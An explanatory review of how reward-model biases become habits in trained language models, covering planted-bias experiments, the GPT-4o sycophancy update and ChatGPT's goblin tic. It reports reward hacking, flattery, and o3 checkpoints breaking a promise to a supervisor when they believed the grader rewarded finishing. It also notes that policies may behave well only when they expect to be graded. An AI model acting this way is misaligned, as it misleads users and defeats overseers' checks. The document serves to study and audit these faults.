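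A second experiment by Lai and colleagues avoids the lineage problem. They trained pairs of reward models from the same starting model, rewarding one for correct verdicts only and the other for correct verdicts with sound reasons. At 8 billion parameters, the two differed in accuracy by less than a point on all three benchmarks, but the second gave unsound reasons less often. They report that the second kind of reward model produced consistently better policies.

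Evidence from personalised answers is too limited to add much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, higher than two other personalised benchmarks. The printed values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, which is too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

In robotics, by contrast, *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the robot policy trained with it. But "accuracy" here means how close the predicted reward is to the true one on average, so it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The researchers could also take the true reward from a simulator, whereas chatbot developers have only people's judgements or another model's.

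## Do the flaws found in a reward model appear in the trained policy?

Some of a reward model's flaws appear in the trained policy, and the size of the reward for a flaw only partly explains which ones do. A rewarded flaw must appear in the policy's answers before training can reinforce it. A flaw can also become more common without being rewarded itself.

### How a bonus becomes a habit

Under a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose a trait, such as opening with "Okay", adds Δ to the reward regardless of the rest of the answer, and answers with the trait are otherwise as good as answers without it. Adding up the probabilities of the two groups gives

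new odds of the trait = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

where the odds are the share of answers with the trait divided by the share without it.

With Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. A trait in 1% of answers starts with odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 148 gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, so the trait ends up in 60% of answers. The same multiplier raises a trait from one answer in a billion to about one in 7 million, which is still too rare for any ordinary test of the policy to catch.

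The starting rate can therefore matter more than the bonus. In the leading Skywork model, Wang and colleagues measured bonuses of about 1.2 points for triple spaces and 0.9 points for ending with "Hope this helps!", each on one topic. Suppose a policy initially uses triple spaces in one answer in a billion and the sign-off in 1%. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy would use triple spaces in 0.016% of answers and the sign-off in 98.8%. The starting rates are invented to illustrate the researchers' caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

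A weaker KL penalty makes the multiplier much larger. The Rufus-Air developers used β = 0.001 in one training stage. At that value, a bonus of 0.5 gives a multiplier of e⁵⁰⁰, and the formula predicts that even the one-in-a-billion trait will appear in almost every answer. Training stops long before it reaches the policy the formula describes, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict which flaws will appear.

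### What real training adds

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. The counselling policy that Baldo and colleagues trained wrote 512 answers in each of 200 steps, or 102,400 in all. A trait initially present in 1% of answers would appear about five times in the first step. If the initial rate were one in a billion and didn't change, the trait would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at all during the run.

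Rarity slows training even when no sampling error gets in the way. In the simplest kind of policy, an update changes a trait's logit by its probability times its advantage. If p is the share of answers with the trait, the trait's advantage is Δ(1 − p), so

change in the trait's logit = step size × p(1 − p)Δ

The time a rare trait takes to become common is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is its starting frequency. Starting from one in a billion takes about ten million times as long as starting from 1%.

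The push also fades as p approaches 1, because once nearly every answer opens with "Okay", the opening adds almost nothing to the reward variance. If a developer then replaced the bonus with a penalty, little would change at first, because the policy would rarely produce an answer without "Okay" for training to reinforce.

Language models differ from this simple policy because all their answers depend on the same weights. Reinforcing "Okay" in one conversation makes it more likely in others, including conversations where the policy had never used it. Reinforcing a common habit could also make a related rare one more likely, which would make the starting rate a less reliable guide.

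Excessive length is the oldest well-known flaw to reach trained policies. Singhal and colleagues described policies that gave overly long answers in 2023, and Wang and colleagues cite their work as an example of reward hacking. Policies learn this flaw easily because any sample of answers includes longer and shorter ones for the reward model to score. Changing the reward can also change the length of answers, as Lamparth and colleagues showed with a length penalty. But several newer reward models penalise length in tests on maths problems, so the 2023 result is weak evidence of how they would affect a policy.

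### Planted biases: six exploited, two ignored

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in the reward, so they knew which biases a policy could exploit. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on scores from an LLM judge that applied written criteria. A second judge added 0.5 points whenever an answer had one chosen trait. The researchers recorded the two scores separately so they could see when the policy was earning the bonus without doing the task any better.

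They used four traits: particular words, warm closing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a three-part format. They tried each one on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health questions), for a total of eight runs. The reward came from LLM judges instead of a reward model, but the policy is trained on a score either way.

An auditor who measured bias strength would have found the same half-point bonus in all eight runs, but the policy exploited it in only six. In the other two, it didn't learn to add warm phrases on VerInstruct or to use the three-part format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these traits were too rare in those settings and that much longer training might have produced them.

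Hacking began at very different times for the six exploited biases. The table compares the step at which it began with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio divides the odds of the trait among answers that did the task well by its odds among answers that didn't, so a value above 1 means the trait was more common in good answers.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
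|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Warm phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both datasets, hacking began later when the trait was less common in good answers, probably because ordinary training on the task makes good answers more common, along with any traits they have. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so improvement on the task tended to reduce it at first.

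The step at which hacking starts depends on how hacking is defined. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds for the bonus collected and for the trait's share of high-scoring answers, and reported the most frequent result. For the three-part format, the starting step ranged from 301 to 443. The order in which hacking started within each dataset is more certain, because the ranges don't overlap. Still, six runs is a small sample, and the comparison leaves out the two runs in which no hacking occurred.

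After hacking began, most of the traits spread quickly, but the three-part format spread slowly, apparently because it was hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B for each trait, it produced the format correctly in 66% of attempts and the other three traits in 95% to 100%.

Larger bonuses made hacking start earlier but didn't help with that difficulty. The researchers varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 points, and the format always took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. In the formula for the ideal policy, by contrast, tripling Δ would cube the multiplier.

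The exploited biases also hurt performance. Training with no planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Broader benchmarks were less sensitive to this harm. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as its judge, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward some of the same habits. A developer who checked only that benchmark could have concluded that the flawed reward was better.

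### Flaws that come with better answers

The formula assumed that answers with and without a trait are equally good otherwise. If they aren't, it needs another factor:

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β) × (average of exp(q/β) with the trait) / (average of exp(q/β) without it)

Here q is the reward for everything except the trait, and the averages are over the starting policy's answers. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.1 points for mentioning a brand, but answers that mention it earn 0.6 points more for everything else. Their net advantage is 0.5 points, so with β = 0.1 the odds of a brand mention rise 148-fold. The rise would be the same if the reward model added 0.5 points for the mention itself, with all else equal.

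In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to have this property. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. Only the chosen answer mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. When two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so the imbalance didn't come from a preference for the word itself. People who labelled pairs under the same instructions produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%.

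A reward model trained on these pairs favored answers containing the word "AI". On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it gave the version with "AI" an average of 5.84 points and the version without it 5.23, a bias strength of 0.61. When the researchers trained the original policy on this reward model with PPO, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%. An audit with counterfactual pairs would have found the flaw that appeared in the policy.

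The result with other developers' reward models is harder for an auditor to deal with. Hahm and colleagues ran the same test, with similar pairs, on four that score well on RewardBench, including a Skywork model and SARM. All four scored the versions without "AI" higher, so they passed. Yet when the researchers used them to pick the best of N answers from the same policy, the share with "AI" rose as N grew. The reward models gave higher scores to the better-written answers, and those answers mentioned "AI". This experiment used only best-of-N, so it doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning would have increased that share.

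Two further tests separate the reward model's effect from the policy's. In the first, the researchers built policies with different links between the word "AI" and answer quality, and trained a new reward model for each. With a weak link, best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2%. With almost no link, the share didn't rise.

In the second test, they trained reward models on the biased preference pairs and used them to train ordinary policies, in which the word "AI" had no connection with answer quality. PPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another, measured at the checkpoint that beat the starting policy most often. A biased reward model was therefore enough to change a policy, but the change was much smaller than when the policy's own good answers had the same trait.

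Developers can't easily fix this by making the reward model more robust. Two methods designed to resist irrelevant features, InfoRM and RRM, kept the share of answers mentioning "AI" to at most 59% and 67% during PPO. But their policies also improved less, winning at most 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting policy. The policy trained with a third method, WARM, won more than 90%, but nearly all its answers mentioned "AI". As long as the best answers have the trait, suppressing it also loses some quality.

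Hahm and colleagues got similar results under best-of-N with nine other traits, including sexist claims, promotion of Nike and a wish for self-preservation. They deliberately trained each policy to link the trait with quality, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. Milder links seem likely, because a language model may have learned careful reasoning and a verbal tic from the same examples.

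This gives auditors some reason to compare raw rewards after all. Counterfactual pairs hold everything else fixed, but training reinforces whatever a policy's high-scoring answers have in common. Predicting the policy's habits therefore also requires measuring the raw association between trait and reward in its own answers. For example, a reward model whose scores don't depend on length itself can still make a policy's answers longer if the longer ones contain more correct facts.

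### "Okay", "galactic" and the limits of repair

Baldo and colleagues planted no flaws in their counselling and story-writing experiments. By the end of training, the counselling replies opened with "Okay" and the stories contained "galactic". The story policy declined much as the counselling policy did. Its reward kept rising, but its score on EQ-Bench, a writing benchmark, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8.

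One exchange illustrates the counselling policy's habits. A patient, asked whether they had managed to pause before reacting to an irritation, wrote only "Kinda took over". The policy began its reply with "Okay", went back over the patient's week at length and listed three exercises in bullet points. On MindEval, the counselling benchmark, the score for natural, unformulaic communication fell the most, from 3.29 at the policy's best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training.

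The researchers were testing a method called Dynalize, which looks for such habits while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their rewards and describes a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. The description becomes a penalty, and a smaller model checks every later answer against the current list. The reward used in training is then

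reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the answer triggers

Dynalize drops a penalty once the sampled answers stop triggering it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties for faults such as asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length and lecturing on how a technique works.

| Training | MindEval, best | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
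| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The policies trained with Dynalize scored lower on the reward model but did better on the benchmarks. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. However, two other judge models gave similar or larger gaps on MindEval.

Baldo and colleagues checked the policy trained without penalties against the same list of 20 faults. More than 90% of its replies had at least one. The average was over four per reply, almost triple the average at the start of training, so the starting policy must already have averaged more than one. Much of the damage therefore came from existing habits becoming more frequent, as expected from the odds formula. Opening with "Okay" is a partial exception because almost no replies did so at first, but there could still have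 been a few per training step, which is plenty for training to reinforce.

The story policy picked up a habit in the reasoning it wrote before each story, although the reward model scored only the story. The share of these reasoning passages that named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model could not reward this directly, so Δ was zero, and an audit of the reward model alone would have missed the habit. It most likely spread because such reasoning tended to come before stories that scored well.

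When the counselling reward model was retrained on pairs that targeted the known faults, the new policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell. The faults in the new run overlap a good deal with the old ones, although Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different. At least five of the 15 new penalties they list concern stacked questions, restating the patient's words or explaining the clinical rationale, all of which were on the old list. The retraining doesn't seem to have removed even the faults it targeted.

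Some of the other faults were new. One penalty describes replies of a word or two, such as "Night.", that end a conversation coldly. Most of the original faults made replies longer, so this could be an overcorrection like the one Fein and colleagues suspect in newer reward models. The researchers don't report how often each original fault occurred under the new reward model, which would show whether retraining at least weakened it.

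The study also leaves the main question partly open, because the researchers found the faults in the policy's answers and never measured their bias strengths. An auditor could partly fill this gap by checking whether adding a galactic setting to a story raises its score, since the reward model for stories and its prompts come from LitBench, a published project. However, it is unclear whether anyone would have thought of that test before seeing the trained policy.

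### Can a policy find rarer flaws by reasoning about its grader?

So far, policies have avoided some of their reward models' flaws because the traits those flaws reward are rare, and training can reinforce a trait only after the policy produces it. A policy that can predict what its reward model scores highly might produce such a trait to get a high score, even if it had almost never done so before.

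*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured the tendency this would require, which it calls reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test that marks answers or a system that monitors the model in use.

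Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. In a summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers give the example of a model that hacks its reward by always skipping difficult software tests, out of habit and without thinking about a grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour will be rewarded.

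To measure the tendency, the researchers changed what a model believed and watched what it did. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, claiming that the grader prefers one coding style and the developer prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Their measure for a style f is

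grader gap = (share of answers using f when the grader prefers it) − (share using f when the developer prefers it)

A model that ignores both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader's preference would have a gap of 100 points. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

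They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

The same held for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

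Training a model to hack rewards also seems to make it attend more to graders in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version's grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model Redwood trained this way, based on Kimi K2.5.

These results show that a belief about the grader can change what a model does, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen that effect. But the researchers supplied the beliefs and didn't test whether a policy can discover an unknown quirk of a reward model by reasoning. To do that, the policy would have to form a correct belief from scores it never reads.

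A policy could more easily predict grader flaws that people have already written about. Text on the internet describes graders that reward flattery, lists and confident answers, so a language model could predict these flaws without any evidence from its own training. It would have much less basis for predicting that a grader rewards triple spaces. Reasoning about the grader therefore seems most likely to make the policy show known flaws where it otherwise rarely would, such as flattery in a legal memo.

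A model's guesses about what the grader rewards can also be wrong. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise an alignment test, in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the grader always rewards following instructions. A policy that acts on this mistake could show a fault that the reward model doesn't have. A sound reward model will give the mistaken behaviour a lower score if it appears during training, but nothing corrects it if it appears only in situations that training never covered.

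### Listing faults, ranking them and ruling them out

An auditor who reports that a reward model favours some trait might mean that a policy trained with it could learn the trait, or that it is likely to. If the audit finds no such preference, the auditor might conclude that the policy won't learn the trait. These three claims need different evidence.

Listing a possible fault requires the least evidence. If a trait raises the reward in counterfactual pairs from several rewriting models, a policy could gain reward by adopting it. A perfect audit of the planted biases would have listed eight faults, six of which appeared after training. Such a list is useful to a developer who can check a policy for each fault, but it can miss habits like the one in the story policy's reasoning.

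Ranking faults by likelihood also requires knowledge of the policy. The eight planted biases all had the same strength, so strength alone couldn't have ranked them. The auditor should also sample answers from the policy before training, count how many have each trait, and compare the rewards of answers with and without it. Running best-of-N on the same samples gives a rough preview of training with little compute, because it combines the trait's reward bonus, its starting rate and its link with quality. It can't replace a training run, because it multiplies a trait's rate by at most N. With 1,000 samples per prompt, a trait that starts in one answer in a billion would appear in at most one selected answer in a million.

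None of these studies ranked a reward model's faults in advance and then trained a policy to check the ranking. The odds ratios for the planted biases come closest, but they cover six runs and show only when each fault began. Researchers could learn much more by measuring a few dozen traits in a published reward model and publishing a forecast for a particular policy. They would then train that policy several times and count how often each trait appeared.

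The evidence so far doesn't justify ruling out a fault because an audit didn't find it. Four reward models passed the keyword test but still selected answers with the keyword. The counselling model was retrained on 15,000 new examples of what to avoid, but its policy kept some of the old faults and added others.

A developer can rule out more by testing the trained policy. If none of 1,000 replies shows a particular trait, its true rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This result covers only the traits checked and the version of the policy tested, since another 200 steps of training could change it.

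It therefore makes sense to keep checking during training. Wang, Hao and their colleagues built an agent that reads a run's prompts, answers, total scores and grading criteria and looks for the step where hacking began. The agent isn't told about the planted bias. By comparing early and late checkpoints, the better version found the hacking in all six runs and placed its start within the reference range or at most six steps before it. A simpler monitor that examined 16 checkpoints one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

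Such checks work less well on a policy that seeks reward. It may behave well whenever it expects someone to grade its answer, and the developer's sample may contain only answers that it expected someone to grade.

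## What happened when OpenAI traced faults in ChatGPT back to rewards?

OpenAI has published accounts of two faults in ChatGPT that it traced to training rewards. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, and from late 2025 a series of models mentioned goblins more and more often. In both cases, OpenAI examined the rewards only after people had noticed the behaviour.

Tracing a fault is easy when there is only one reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an older case in which Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI optimised a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. The GPT model learned to steer every text toward a wedding party. ChatGPT's training combines many rewards, so a strange habit has many possible sources.

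### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

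The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, involving fresher data, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to sycophancy once combined with the others. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings likely amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

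OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. Users never saw the answers the policy wrote during training, so OpenAI had to predict how they would rate those answers, presumably with a model trained on past ratings.

Adding a new signal can change a policy even if the old signal stays the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose flattery loses 0.5 points under the primary signal and gains 0.6 under the ratings signal, and the starting model flatters in half its answers. The last column shows the result of the odds formula for the ideal policy, with β = 0.1.

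| Weight of primary signal | Weight of ratings signal | Net reward for flattery | Answers that flatter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.17 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | 62.2 |

In the middle row, flattery is more than 20 times as common as before, even though the combined reward still penalises it. An auditor who checked only whether the combined reward favoured flattery would find no fault.

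Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more definite conclusion than OpenAI's, writing that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That fits *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the days after the launch, in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But none of these accounts describes retraining the model without the ratings signal, which would test this explanation directly.

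Some evidence also points to other causes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those include the March version that OpenAI went back to, so the April changes can't explain all of the behaviour. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claims to have extracted the update's system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. The text included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, some of the sycophancy may have come from an instruction rather than a reward.

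### Why OpenAI's tests didn't stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

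OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. These users liked the update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to return each day. However, the tests partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings the update had trained the model on. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in such tests, so the result was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

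The only warning came from people who talked to the model. OpenAI says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because of its good results with users.

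By Sunday, two days after the rollout, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a return to the March version that took about 24 hours. It could roll back before it understood the cause because it still had the earlier model. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

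### Following the goblins to a reward

The goblin habit developed more slowly. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider these increases especially alarming at the time.

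Mentions rose much further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where they occurred. ChatGPT offered several personalities, each with its own system prompt. In the prompt for "Nerdy", OpenAI asked for a playful mentor who acknowledged the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

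This pointed to the rewards for following a personality. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped the researchers compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score answers with either word higher.

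OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the reward had no bias either way, 16 or more of 21 would favour the creatures only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance is slightly more plausible than that figure suggests, because the researchers picked this signal from several.

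The comparison didn't use counterfactual pairs, so it can't distinguish a bonus for the word "goblin" from a bonus for the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Training would reinforce the word either way, but the difference matters for the fix, because a reward for playfulness could encourage some other tic once the goblins were gone.

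OpenAI also doesn't state whether the Nerdy reward was a trained reward model or an LLM judge. If it was an LLM judge, its developers could have read and rewritten the judge's instructions. If it was a trained reward model, the preference for creatures could have come from the annotators, the choice of answers they compared or the base model. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes human evaluators ranking the responses, and eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* describes human reviewers who unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors, but OpenAI's account mentions neither group.

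### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. Researchers tracked both settings over training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. Most mentions could still have come from answers given with the Nerdy prompt. For example, if mentions rose tenfold from 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of others, they would reach 10% and 0.1%.

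Growth was less even in the released models. PC Gamer reports that in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. Other parts of training, or the other personalities' prompts, may have limited the word's use. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training, but the transfer seems to have been partial in the released models.

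Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread on small open models. They fine-tuned each model on answers containing "goblin" under a single system prompt, then tried other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", a Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others, so the habit mostly stayed with that prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model further from its default state, as measured from its activations.

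On that evidence, a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have spread less than it did. But Zhao and colleagues mostly taught habits with examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned its habit from rewards. In their one reinforcement learning experiment, a model learned to cheat on coding problems under a programmer prompt. It cheated 49.8% of the time under that prompt and 53.6% of the time under a prompt that forbade cheating.

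They also limited the spread by adding a KL penalty that applied only under the default prompt. In the Llama model, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%.

OpenAI suggests that the habit may also have spread through its training data. The reward makes the policy mention goblins more often, and developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. The fine-tuned model uses the word more readily, which produces more examples containing it. OpenAI found many instances of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

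GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. This is consistent with the loop but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use. OpenAI also reports no comparison run with the creature examples removed.

The delay also made the fault harder to undo. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it had to rely on an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Going back to an earlier model would have helped little, because mentions of goblins had been increasing since at least GPT-5.1.

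### Could an earlier audit have found these faults?

An audit before training could plausibly have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because people already knew what to look for. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. ARGO later found signs of it in the reward model for ordinary users' preferences, though Sodhi and colleagues don't say that the April update used that reward model.

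An auditor would have needed to score pairs of flattering and plain answers with the whole combination of rewards, before and after the change, and check whether the penalty on flattery had shrunk. Finding that the ratings signal favored agreement wouldn't have been enough, because the effect depended on how much weight the signal received. Scoring the pairs requires no training run, but it would have missed any effect of memory, fresher data or the system prompt, so the finished model would still have needed a sycophancy test. The March version would have been a poor baseline for either test because it was already too sycophantic.

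The goblins would have been much harder to find in advance. Adding a line about goblins to an ARGO rubric would barely have improved it if few answers mentioned them. An automated bias search could have proposed creature metaphors if it had sampled answers under the Nerdy prompt. But it would probably have discarded them, because it keeps only features that a judge dislikes in a single answer, and OpenAI itself calls one "little goblin" harmless or even charming.

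Counting words during training had a better chance of catching the fault. Someone had to suspect the word "goblin" before OpenAI could compare answers with and without it, but a program can make the same comparison for every word in the policy's answers. Testing 50,000 words at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 2,500 false alarms. The developer could shorten the list by keeping only words that come with higher rewards in most datasets and also become more common during training.

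Comparing successive models before release could also work, if the developer checks each personality separately. If 1 in 1,000 Nerdy answers from GPT-5.2 mentioned a goblin, the 3,881% rise would produce about 40 mentions in 1,000 answers from GPT-5.4, which is hard to overlook. If the default personality started at the same rate, its 64% rise would produce between one and two mentions on average.

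Real users' prompts may be especially useful for such comparisons. Jayjader, a forum commenter, quotes OpenAI describing another fault in GPT-5.1. A training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model began using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Tests built from conversations with the earlier GPT-5 exposed this new behaviour, which was still present when OpenAI released the model. The quotation is second-hand.

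Detecting a fault early helps only if someone investigates it. OpenAI had measured the 175% rise by November 2025, but it didn't trace the habit to a reward until several months later, after GPT-5.4 had launched. The comparison that identified the Nerdy reward used answers from training, so OpenAI might have been able to run it in November if it had thought the extra mentions of goblins were worth investigating.

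## What can outsiders learn when the reward model is not published?

OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward because it had the training answers and their scores. Outsiders usually have neither, and developers' published accounts only partly make up for this. The Step 3.5 Flash report, for example, describes how its developers trained their reward model, but the GLM-5 report does not describe how its outcome models were trained. Rufus-Air's developers used a public reward model, which anyone can download and test.

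When a developer publishes less than that, an outsider can test open reward models and assume the closed one is similar, or try to infer the reward from the policy.

### Open reward models as stand-ins

Open reward models are most useful for predicting faults that very different reward models share, such as the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues measured and the lower accuracy on African American Language that Mire and colleagues found. A closed reward model probably has these weaknesses too, unless its developer has trained against them.

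Other preferences are harder to infer from open reward models, because these models disagree about length and inherit some of their values from their base models. A company may use its own base model and annotators, so an outsider can't tell which open model most resembles the company's. Several open reward models also share Skywork's preference data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among models trained on separate data.

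### Rebuilding a reward from two policies

With a policy from before and after reinforcement learning, an outsider could calculate the implicit reward, but this requires each model's probability for every answer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use only sampled answers. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting policy, and train a new network, R, to pick out the first. The loss is

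−log [ exp(R(trained policy's answer)) / sum of exp(R(answer)) over all five answers ]

If R scores the trained policy's answer 2 and the other four 0, it gives that answer a 65% probability of being the right choice, compared with 20% for guessing. With unlimited data, the best R equals the implicit reward divided by β, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

*IR³* tests this on policies trained with five known reward models, including ArmoRM. The rebuilt rewards ranked 83.8% to 87.8% of answer pairs in the same order as the originals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results contradict this.) With GPT-4 as judge, new policies trained on the rebuilt rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original policies, so their answers were nearly as good. An earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), used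 the same general approach to recover a reward for avoiding toxic language.

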